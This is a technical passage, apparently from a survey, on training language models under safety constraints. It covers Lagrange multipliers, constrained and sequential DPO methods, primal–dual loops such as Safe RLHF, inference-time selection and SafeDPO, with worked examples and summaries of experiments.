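The derivation treats the reward and the costs as known, but in practice they come from learned models, so the calculation controls the scores and not the harm itself. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in a safety model, measured on responses from the reference policy, cause violations of a similar order. In Wachi and colleagues' analysis, the bound on violations grows exponentially with the error divided by β, where the error includes errors in the multiplier as well as in the scores. Accurate estimates are therefore more important when the KL penalty is weak.

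### Multipliers for the four responses

In the four-response example, β = 1 and each limit is 10%. With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 6·exp(−λ₁) : 3·exp(−λ₂) : 2 : 1. If A and B each get 10%, C and D share the other 80%. The terms for C and D add up to 3, so all four must add up to 3/0.8 = 3.75, and the terms for A and B must each be 10% of that, or 0.375. So exp(−λ₁) = 1/16 and exp(−λ₂) = 1/8, which gives λ₁ = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 and λ₂ = ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

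| Response | No limits | A 10% limit on each criterion | One pooled limit of 20% | First multipliers, different reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (breaks criterion 1) | 50% | 10% | 13.3% | 18.2% |
| B (breaks criterion 2) | 25% | 10% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| C (safe) | 16.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 48.5% |
| D (refusal) | 8.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 24.2% |

The limits lower the best achievable objective from 1.10 to 0.42. The multipliers also show how much a small change in a limit would change that objective. Loosening the limit on criterion 1 from 10% to 11% would raise the objective by about 0.027, close to λ₁ times 0.01.

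In the fourth column, the developer limits the sum of the two costs to 20%, so one multiplier, ln 12 ≈ 2.48, covers both. The model meets this pooled limit exactly but breaks criterion 1 in 13.3% of its answers. A is more helpful than B, so the model gives A more often when both carry the same penalty. The objective rises slightly, to 0.43, because the pooled limit is weaker than the two separate ones.

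For the last column, suppose the developer keeps the multipliers ln 16 and ln 8 but starts from a model that gives A 40% of the time and the other three 20% each. The rate of breaking criterion 1 rises to 18.2%, nearly twice the limit. The combined reward is the same as before, and it was exactly right for the old reference policy. Changing the limits or the mix of prompts also changes the right multipliers:

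| Change to the example | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Reference policy gives A 40%, the rest 20% each | ln 32 ≈ 3.47 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Limit on criterion 1 falls to 5% | ln 34 ≈ 3.53 | ln 8.5 ≈ 2.14 |
| Half of all prompts have only safe responses | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

In the last row, the harmless prompts use none of the allowance, so the model can give A and B each 20% of the time on the risky prompt and still average 10% for each. A developer who copies the weights from another model, or from an earlier version of their own, has no reason to expect them to enforce the same limits.

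Wachi and colleagues give an upper bound that developers can use to get a rough idea of the multipliers in advance. For any policy that stays strictly within the limits, each multiplier is at most the gap between the best constrained objective and that policy's objective, divided by the policy's margin on the corresponding limit. Always answering C leaves a margin of 0.1 and has an objective of −0.69, so neither multiplier can exceed 1.11/0.1, or about 11. The true values are much smaller, but the bound shows that multipliers can become very large when even the safest policy barely meets a limit.

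### Overlapping criteria

Tightening the limit on criterion 1 also raised the multiplier for criterion 2, from ln 8 to ln 8.5. This happens because A and B share a fixed total probability, which gives their costs a covariance of −0.01 at the solution. A larger multiplier for criterion 1 therefore moves some probability to B, and the multiplier for criterion 2 has to rise to keep B at 10%.

When two safety criteria overlap, their scores have a positive covariance, so raising the multiplier on one improves the average scores on both. In the extreme case, suppose a developer adds two privacy classifiers that always give the same score, with the same limit on each. Only the sum of their multipliers affects the reward, so if the right total is 3, multipliers of 3 and 0 work as well as 1.5 and 1.5. The best policy is still unique even though the multipliers are not. Huang and colleagues prove that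 the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the safety scores is the same for every response to a prompt.

Ordinary correlation doesn't break that condition, but it makes the multipliers hard to estimate. If two costs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, the dual function curves 39 times less when one multiplier rises and the other falls than when both rise together. A small sampling error can then shift a lot of weight from one multiplier to the other. This hardly changes the policy, because the two costs are nearly interchangeable, but it makes the individual multipliers unreliable measures of how much each criterion matters. The split may also start to affect the policy if the two criteria are less correlated on new prompts.

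### Calculating the multipliers before training

Z_λ(x) is an average over the reference policy's responses, so a developer can estimate g using only responses from a model they already have. Huang and colleagues use this in a method called MoCAN, which trains the language model once.

1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and score them with a reward model and the safety models.
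2. Minimise the dual function on the stored scores. For any trial multipliers, give each response a weight of exp(r_λ/β), compute the weighted average costs, compare them with the limits and adjust. If a multiplier goes below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Use the final multipliers to combine the scores into one reward. Take pairs of responses and draw a winner for each pair at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that this reward implies.
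4. Train on these artificial comparisons with DPO.

If the developer changes a limit or β, the scores from step 1 are still usable.

A second method, PeCAN, is for developers who have comparisons on each criterion but no scoring models. It uses DPO to train a separate model on each set of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for each safety property. The log-ratio between each model and the reference policy is the score for that criterion, and the remaining steps are the same as in MoCAN. With ten safety properties, PeCAN needs twelve training runs, including the final one.

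Huang and colleagues tested both methods in 2024 on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For MoCAN, they sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated multipliers for eight safety margins, from −1.4 to 5.4. The trained models' safety scores improved by close to the predicted amount and nearly met the margins. The same safety model was used to calculate the multipliers and judge the results, so this is better evidence that the calculation works than that the answers are safe. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN was the safest method tested at any given level of helpfulness. PeCAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to log-ratios that tracked helpfulness and safety imperfectly.

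They also found that about 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier, but that fewer than about 100 responses per prompt made it too large, especially for strict limits. In the extreme case of one response per prompt, that response gets all the weight whatever the multiplier is, so the estimated cost never falls and the search keeps raising the multiplier. An inflated multiplier makes the model more cautious but unnecessarily less helpful.

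The theory covers any number of limits, but all these experiments used only one because, according to Huang and colleagues, suitable datasets were lacking. That limit applied to a single cost covering many kinds of harm, so it resembles the pooled limit in the example. The experiments do not show how accurately the method would set ten multipliers at once.

### Direct preference optimisation with fixed or changing weights

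DPO can also use a combined reward without new labels. Suppose the labels reflect helpfulness, and the developer wants the best policy for r − λc. For that policy, β times the log-ratio gives r − λc, up to a constant for each prompt. The helpfulness gap between two responses is therefore β times the difference in log-ratios plus λ times the difference in costs. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

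−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + λ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l))).

If the more helpful response also has a higher cost, the last term is positive, and the loss puts less pressure on the model to favour that response. If the cost gap is large enough, the best policy favours the less helpful one. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO, 2023) uses a loss of this kind with weights that the developer chooses. If those weights equal λ*, its optimum solves the constrained problem, but the method has no step for finding λ*. Wachi and colleagues add that MODPO still needs a separate reward or cost model, and that its dataset must cover both criteria for the same responses.

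Constrained DPO does search for the multiplier. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) start with a fixed set of response pairs, score every response for reward and cost, and then repeat three steps.

1. In each pair, label the response with the higher r − λc as the winner.
2. Train a model on these labels with DPO.
3. Estimate the model's average cost from 4 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below.

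After 15 rounds, the method returns the model with the highest reward among those within the limit. In the experiment on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the limit on average cost was zero, and λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1, trained with Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 |
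| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The model with λ = 0.4 has an average cost just under the limit, as the theory predicts. Its costs varied widely between responses, with a reported spread of ±16.70 around the average. It gave instructions when asked how to smuggle goods across a border, while the model with λ = 1 described how to import goods legally, even though both models met the limit on average cost. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less informative because Beaver-v1 had a different starting model and stayed far below the limit.

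Liu, Zheng and Sun's proof that DPO finds the right policy for each λ requires labels drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. To save computation, they always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred in their experiments, so a response that won by 0.01 got the same label as one that won by 10. Their λ of 0.4 is therefore not quite the multiplier in the formula. Measuring the trained model's cost in step 3 corrects for much of this, because the method adjusts λ to the model's actual behaviour. MoCAN has no such correction because it predicts that behaviour in advance and trains only once.

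Huang and colleagues also object that the update in Constrained DPO doesn't stop λ from falling below zero. If the most helpful policy were already well within the limit, λ could become negative, which would reward the model for causing harm. MoCAN solves this problem by resetting negative values to zero.

### Training on one criterion at a time

The exponential in the formula for π_λ turns a sum of scores into a product. With one cost,

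π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−λc(x, y)/β).

The first two factors give the policy that results from training on helpfulness alone. The third has the form of another round of preference training, with that policy as the new reference and a KL penalty of strength β/λ. Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, therefore trains on helpfulness and then on safety, and the two rounds can use different datasets and algorithms. Splitting the training this way works only with the usual KL penalty, since other measures of distance don't produce an exponential.

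Wachi and colleagues extend the result to n limits by adding a round for each. Round i starts from the policy that the previous round produced and uses a penalty of strength β/λᵢ. In theory, the order of this sequence of preference optimisations makes no difference. In the four-response example, the rounds go as follows:

| After training on | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 50% | 25% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
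| Criterion 1, λ₁ = ln 16 | 5.9% | 47.1% | 31.4% | 15.7% |
| Criterion 2, λ₂ = ln 8 | 10% | 10% | 53.3% | 26.7% |

The round on criterion 1 nearly doubles the rate of B, and the round on criterion 2 brings A back up from 5.9% to 10%. Wachi and colleagues see an advantage in being able to evaluate the model after each round, but with several limits these checks can mislead. Suppose the developer stops the second round as soon as A reaches 10%, which takes a multiplier of ln 9. Reducing B to 10% in the last round then pushes A back up to 16.4%, so the final model breaks the first limit even though each round ended at its own. The developer therefore has to calculate the multipliers jointly, even if the training is sequential.

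SACPO doesn't calculate the multipliers. Wachi and colleagues trained models with a range of values of β/λ, and they also tried P-SACPO, an approximation that takes less computation. It trains one model on helpfulness, retrains it on safety with a deliberately large multiplier, and then averages the parameters of the two models. This should roughly work, because averaging the two models' log-probabilities with a weight of q on the safer model, then rescaling, would give exactly the policy for q times the large multiplier. Averaging parameters is a different operation, so the developer still has to measure the merged model's costs.

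The 2024 experiments used the same Alpaca model, and GPT-4 judged answers to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile prompts for harmlessness. Training with DPO on helpfulness and then on safety greatly improved harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness, and the resulting models beat Safe RLHF on both. Reversing the order usually gave similar results, though they differed noticeably when β/λ was 0.01. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the order. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, worked well for the helpfulness round but did much worse than DPO for the safety round. Wachi and colleagues could not explain this with confidence. Like the MoCAN experiments, these used a single safety criterion.

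### Applying the multiplier without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the combined reward to choose between its responses. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call their version LARA. To find the multiplier λ for one cost, they sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and minimise the dual function. They can do this with a binary search because the average cost never increases as λ rises. When a user sends a prompt, the system samples several responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

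They varied the limit for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, choosing the best of 20 responses each time. Lower costs mean safer responses, and most of the costs here are negative.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
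| −5.00 | none exists | – |

The first two limits are so loose that the multiplier is zero. The multiplier rises tenfold between −4.25 and −4.50, because the model has few responses with costs that low, and by −5.00 the problem has no solution. A developer who guessed a weight of 2 would have met the −4.25 limit with some margin but missed the −4.50 limit, with no warning that the −4.50 limit was almost impossible to meet.

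In most of the rows where the multiplier is positive, the average cost is about 0.13 below the limit, whereas an exact solution would have no gap. Chittepu and colleagues say that for this kind of selection the multiplier corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem. This is only approximately true, because picking the best of 20 depends on the ranking of the scores, while π_λ depends on their sizes and on β. For methods that steer the model word by word, Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier as a heuristic.

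They also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is too loose to use in practice. If the reward, the cost and the multiplier are all at most 1 in size and β = 0.1, the constant in front of the error from sampling K responses exceeds 10³⁴, and that error shrinks only as 1/√K. The table is much better evidence that 20 responses can be enough.

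When scored by separate reward and cost models, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF, which retrains the model. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, and conclude that it was largely judging overall quality. That is plausible, but the ratings also fit a less favourable explanation, that the safety gain appears only when measured by cost models similar to the one used to set λ.

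LARA has one cost, so it has one multiplier to find. With n costs, a binary search on each multiplier in turn would have the same problem as the sequential training above, because changing one multiplier affects the other costs. The dual function is still convex, so a developer could minimise it over all n multipliers together, as MoCAN does, and use the resulting reward to choose between responses.

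## Algorithms that adjust the multipliers during training

Instead of calculating the multipliers before training, a developer can measure the costs while the model trains and keep correcting the multipliers.

### The primal–dual loop

These methods are called primal–dual because they alternate between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables). Each round has three steps.

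1. Train the policy on the combined reward r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₙcₙ, using the current multipliers.
2. Sample responses from the new policy and estimate each average cost.
3. Add η(E[cᵢ] − dᵢ) to each multiplier λᵢ, where η is the step size. If the result is below zero, reset it to zero.

Each multiplier rises while the model breaks the corresponding limit and falls while the model stays within it. If the first step finds the best policy exactly, the third step is gradient descent on the dual function.

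In the four-response example, suppose both multipliers start at zero and the step size is 1. The model breaks the two criteria 50% and 25% of the time, against limits of 10%, so the multipliers become 0.4 and 0.15. The best policy then produces A, B, C and D with probabilities in the ratio 6·exp(−0.4) : 3·exp(−0.15) : 2 : 1.

| Round | λ₁ | λ₂ | Breaks criterion 1 | Breaks criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
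| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 41.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 36.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 2.47 | 1.79 | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Solution | 2.77 | 2.08 | 10% | 10% |

Violations of criterion 2 increase in the first round even though their penalty has gone up. The larger penalty on A shifts probability to the other responses, and B gains more from this than it loses to its own penalty. B doesn't fall below its original 25% until the fourth round. A developer who looked only at criterion 2 might wrongly conclude that penalising violations had backfired.

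The loop is slow at this step size. A step size of 10 brings both rates within half a percentage point of 10% in four rounds, although the first round overshoots, with rates of 2.9% for A and 17.7% for B. With a step size above 20, the corrections near the solution are too large, and the multipliers swing back and forth without settling.

In real training, measurements from a single batch are noisy. If a model leaks private data in 1% of its answers, about half of all batches of 64 responses contain no leak (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). A multiplier updated from each batch alone would drift down most of the time and occasionally jump up, so developers usually average the measurements over many batches.

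Methods also differ in how far they train the policy before each multiplier update. Li and colleagues distinguish methods that take a few training steps, methods that train almost to the optimum each time, and one-shot methods such as MoCAN, which use the closed-form dual and train the policy only at the end.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues present Safe RLHF as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under limits on cost. They fit a reward model to comparisons on helpfulness and a separate cost model to judgements of harmfulness. The cost model's loss starts with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with the more harmful response as the winner. It then adds −log σ(s · c(x, y)) for each response, where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, so that harmful responses get positive costs and harmless ones get negative costs.

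The language model then trains with PPO on both scores, while the multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J,

where J is a moving average of the cost minus the limit, and α is a learning rate. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive without any need to reset it. It also makes the change in λ roughly proportional to λ², so a multiplier of 0.1 rises about a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1 for the same violation. If a model has been well within its limit for a long time and then starts to break it, the penalty may be slow to return.

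Safe RLHF also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates a similar size as λ grows. This denominator is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't cause the distortion that GRPO's shared denominators do. However, the KL penalty does not shrink with the rest of the score, so its strength relative to helpfulness is β(1 + λ)/2, which doubles when λ rises from 1 to 3. A higher multiplier therefore also keeps the model closer to the reference policy, and the λ that Safe RLHF reaches is not quite the λ* of the previous section.

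The researchers ran the procedure in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, which left a margin below the boundary between safe and harmful.

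Annotators marked 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. In direct comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than the starting model's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

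These are large improvements, but the multiplier accounts for only part of them, because each round also used new prompts, labels and scoring models. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF's first round with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations.

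In theory, the right fixed weight should do as well as an adjusted one, since both lead to the same optimum. The researchers may not have tried the best fixed weight, or changing the weight during training may have helped the model to train. The experiment does show that adjusting the multiplier saved them from guessing it.

How well the multiplier works is limited by the cost model it responds to. In the second and third rounds, the cost models classified about 85% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. Each cost model also gave a single cost for all 14 harm categories that annotators checked. If the language model began to leak more private data while giving less dangerous advice, the average cost, and therefore λ, could stay the same.

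### Oscillation and the average policy

The model and the multipliers respond to each other with a delay. Suppose a model's violation rate exceeds its limit and the multiplier rises. The model needs many training steps to respond, and the multiplier keeps rising until the violation rate falls to the limit. By then the penalty is too high, so the model becomes more cautious than necessary. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the violation rate exceeds the limit again.

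Li and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of maximising the product xy over x while minimising it over y. The solution is x = y = 0. If both variables change at the same time with step size α, the new values are x + αy and y − αx. The distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) at every step, so the pair spirals outwards for any step size, though more slowly when α is smaller.

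The average of the values can still approach the solution if the steps are small enough, because points on opposite sides of the spiral cancel out. Many proofs for primal–dual methods are therefore about the average policy over all rounds. To use that policy, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt.

In practice, developers deploy one model, usually the last. Suppose training alternates between a model that leaks data in 2% of its answers and one that leaks in 18%. The average is 10%, which meets a 10% limit, but training may well end on the second model. Averaging the two models' parameters produces a third model, which the guarantee does not cover.

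### Primal–dual DPO

Du and colleagues apply the loop to DPO to avoid separate reward and cost models. For a given λ, training amounts to SACPO's two rounds of DPO, first on helpfulness comparisons and then on harmlessness comparisons. The main addition is a way to find λ. After training, people label each response in a sample of the model's outputs several times as safe or unsafe. The method converts the share of "unsafe" labels into a cost (for example, a share of 73% corresponds to a cost of 1), then raises or lowers λ and trains again.

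Du and colleagues prove that both the loss of reward and the excess cost approach zero given enough rounds, labels and varied comparisons. One error term shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, each of which trains a model. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards and costs, a policy strictly within the limit and a known upper bound on the multiplier. It also treats the probability of each response as a separate parameter, and the error grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is extremely large for text. A second algorithm collects new comparisons during training and favours responses that the existing data cover poorly. It doesn't need varied comparisons at the start, but its error still depends on the number of responses.

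The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from the K rounds. A developer who draws once and deploys the result could still get one of the models that break the limit.

The experiments used a single cost and started from Alpaca-7B. One version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it did not test the loop that adjusts λ. The other started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted λ for less than an hour, but it measured costs with a cost model that Dai and colleagues had already trained, to save on human labels.

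On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions balanced reward and cost scores better than the rival methods. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the adaptive version clearly beat P-SACPO but did worse than Beaver-v3. The fixed version ran on a single graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, which was not enough to train Beaver-v3. The adaptive version needed four such processors.

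### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues aimed for a guarantee that covers the last policy as well as the average. Their optimistic primal–dual method updates the policy and the multipliers twice in each round. The first update is provisional. The second starts again from the beginning of the round, using the provisional multipliers to update the policy and the provisional policy to update the multipliers. Each is therefore updated using an estimate of how the other will change.

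A simpler version for a multiplier replaces the latest excess cost g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the excess has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3, the multiplier changes as though the excess were 0.2. This slows the multiplier's growth before the model reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot.

The theorem covers any number of limits. If the policy can be any probability distribution, the latest policy and its multipliers approach the solution, and the bound on their remaining distance from it shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires bounded scores, at least one policy strictly within every limit, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability. The suggested step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of limits, so steps for nine limits are a third as long as for one.

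For a neural network, the proof guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. Its size depends on the errors in each training step and on the minimum probability of any response, which is tiny for long texts. The result is reassuring about stability, but developers can't use it to predict how close a real model will come to its limits.

A toy experiment has two responses, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. The model may give the first at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference policy gives it. The best policy is therefore the reference policy itself, with a multiplier of 1. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary loop kept oscillating, while the optimistic method converged to this solution.

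The ordinary loop's failure here depends partly on the order of the updates. Near the solution, if the policy and multiplier updates each use the other's old value, the swings grow by about 2% per step. If the multiplier update uses the new policy instead, as in the three-step loop above, the swings shrink by about 1.5% per step. Updating in that order or taking smaller steps may stop some oscillations without the optimistic correction.

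Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, again with one cost. They applied the correction to the multiplier and trained the policy with ordinary PPO, so this was a simplified version of the method in the theorem. They chose large steps to make the ordinary loop unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. With these settings, the optimistic version met the limit and scored higher than the ordinary loop on both helpfulness and safety. The experiment supports the claim that the correction works with large steps, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned ordinary loop.

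### Cautious limits on secondary objectives

The loop also works with preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, which maximises the win rate on one primary objective while requiring a minimum average win rate on each of the others. A developer might maximise the win rate on helpfulness while requiring the model to win at least 45% of comparisons on harmlessness. MOPO raises the multiplier on any constrained objective whose win rate is too low. Win rates are relative to responses from the policy that generated the data, so, as with the Blackwell winner, the requirement does not limit the actual amount of harm.

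The method's main contribution concerns estimation error. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that rough estimates are often good enough for the primary objective, because training depends mostly on which responses are better. Whether a policy meets a limit, however, depends on the actual value. If sampling error makes a true win rate of 42% look like 46%, the method will accept a policy that breaks a requirement of at least 45%.

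MOPO therefore applies the requirement to a pessimistic estimate. It reweights the data to make the estimated win rate as low as possible, while keeping the reweighted distribution within a KL divergence of ε from the original. Suppose half the sampled comparisons are wins and ε = 0.02. The worst reweighting lowers the estimate from 50% to about 40%, so the multiplier keeps rising even though the plain estimate exceeds the required 45%. A larger ε gives more protection but sacrifices more of the primary objective. This reweighting takes less computation than the standard alternative, which repeatedly resamples the dataset to calculate a confidence interval.

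Once MOPO has the multipliers, it calculates how much more or less likely each response should become, then trains the model to imitate the reference policy's responses, weighting each one accordingly. The estimates come from a fixed dataset, so they don't show whether the finished model meets the requirements.

Agnihotri and colleagues first tested MOPO on two artificial problems, each with two objectives and therefore one limit. Inputs and outputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers knew the true Pareto front. MOPO came close to it, while DPO missed large parts whether it trained on one objective, on pairs where both objectives agreed, or on labels from a weighted sum. In one of the problems, the front has a dent if the policy must give a single output for each input, and weighted sums fail at such dents. The researchers also report that MOPO achieved higher rewards than rival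 methods on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by 2025 standards.

### What a finite network changes

The proof that multipliers solve the constrained problem allows every possible policy. A network can represent only some of them, which causes two difficulties.

First, the network may not reach the best policy for the given multipliers. If it falls short of the best penalised objective by δ, its KL divergence from that policy is δ/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the network's violation rate can then differ from that policy's by up to √(δ/(2β)). With β = 0.1, a shortfall of just 0.001 allows a difference of about 7 percentage points. The primal–dual loop helps because it measures the actual model's violations and corrects the multipliers accordingly.

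The second difficulty remains even with perfect measurements. Suppose a network can represent only three policies, and the only constraint is a 10% limit on violations.

| Policy | Objective | Violations | Objective minus λ × violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.0 | 40% | 1.0 − 0.4λ |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 − 0.1λ |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |

The moderate policy is the best within the limit, but no value of the multiplier λ gives it the highest penalised score. The bold policy scores highest when λ is below 1.5, and the cautious policy scores highest when λ is above 1.5. At 1.5 those two tie at 0.4, and the moderate policy scores 0.35.

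The loop therefore switches between the bold policy, which raises λ, and the cautious one, which lowers it. Over time it spends a quarter of its rounds on the bold policy, so violations average 10%. A random mixture in those proportions would meet the limit with an objective of at least 0.55, but the network cannot represent that mixture as a single policy. The dual function's minimum is also 0.55, and the duality gap is the 0.05 difference between that and the 0.5 achieved by the best single policy.

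Real networks can represent far more than three policies, and the gap shrinks as they come closer to representing every mixture. Du and colleagues cite an extension of MoCAN that trains the model repeatedly and adjusts the multipliers between runs, along with an analysis of this gap. In principle, such methods find the best constrained policy to within an error that depends on what the network can represent. That error is hard to measure for a large language model because nobody can compute the ideal policy for comparison.

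### How many limits the experiments used

The language-model experiments on Safe RLHF, primal–dual DPO and the optimistic method each limited one safety cost. All three started from versions of Alpaca-7B and used data or scoring models from the same group at Peking University, so they are not very independent. Single-cost work is still common. In July 2026, for example, Chittepu and colleagues stated the Safe RLHF problem with one cost.

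Girgis and colleagues adjusted several multipliers at once, with some success, but their constraints concerned driving rules and the format of mathematical answers. In the first round of the four-response example, a multiplier pushed violations from one safety criterion to another, which cannot happen with a single cost. Dai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they intended to extend their framework to more categories of preference.

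## Limits on every response and preference losses with safety labels

Some violations are so serious that a developer won't accept even a low rate of them. The limit then applies to every response, and no finite multiplier can enforce it. Letting the multiplier grow without bound gives a simple policy, which leads to a training loss that needs only preference pairs and a "safe" or "unsafe" label on each response.

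### Letting the penalty grow

Let s(x, y) be 1 if response y to prompt x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and subtract a penalty M from the reward of every unsafe response. The best policy under the KL penalty is then

π_M(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − M · s(x, y))/β).

In the four-response example, A and B are unsafe and β = 1, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 6·exp(−M) : 3·exp(−M) : 2 : 1. As M grows, the first two terms approach zero, and the probabilities of C and D approach 2/3 and 1/3. C is twice as likely as D for every value of M, because the penalty applies only to unsafe responses.

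The limiting policy is also the exact solution under the ban. The earlier argument for the KL-penalised optimum still works among policies that never give an unsafe response, with Z(x) summed over safe responses only. The ban lowers the best objective to −0.29, compared with 0.42 when the developer allows each violation 10% of the time and 1.10 with no limits.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, calculate how large M has to be. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. The probability of an unsafe response is then at most ε if

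M ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β ln((1 − ε)/ε).

In the example, a tolerance of 1% gives M ≥ 6.39 (the exact requirement is 5.69), and a tolerance of one in a million gives M ≥ 15.6. Reducing the tolerance tenfold adds only about 2.3β to the penalty, so a moderate finite penalty would be enough for almost any practical purpose if training found the exact optimum.

### From a ban to a preference loss

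The Bradley–Terry model turns this penalised reward into predictions about comparisons. If an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, a safe response beats it every time. Two safe responses compare exactly as before. Kim and colleagues therefore apply three rules to a dataset of helpfulness comparisons:

1. If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, reverse the pair.
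3. If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

They then train with DPO on the remaining data. In the example, the pair A and B is removed. C and D each win every comparison with A or B, although annotators judging only helpfulness would usually choose the unsafe answer. C still beats D two thirds of the time, so the optimum of the loss is the policy above.

SafeDPO also has a margin Δ. Let u be the quantity inside the DPO loss, that is, β times the winner's log-ratio minus β times the loser's. The loss on a pair is

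−log σ(u − Δ · (s_l − s_w)),

where s_w and s_l are the safety labels of the winner and the loser after the reordering. The margin applies only when a safe response has beaten an unsafe one, and it keeps the pressure on the model high until u is well above Δ. The method needs no reward model, no cost model and no sampling during training.

Kim and colleagues claim that, for every Δ ≥ 0, the loss has the same optimum as the original problem with a limit on every response. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards, and the minimum probability δ of a safe response. They consider the last assumption mild because a model can always refuse.

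The weakest step is the justification for dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs cannot occur under the penalised reward because unsafe responses have zero probability. But the pairs come from the policy that generated the data, which does produce unsafe responses, and the reward only determines which response in a pair is preferred. When both rewards are minus infinity, the model makes no prediction. Dropping these pairs is still harmless at the exact optimum, where both responses have zero probability.

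The dropping rule can matter when data is limited. If every recorded response to a prompt is unsafe, the rule removes that prompt from training, and the model must generalise from other prompts to answer it safely. The starting model probably behaves worst on the removed prompts.

### How well SafeDPO works

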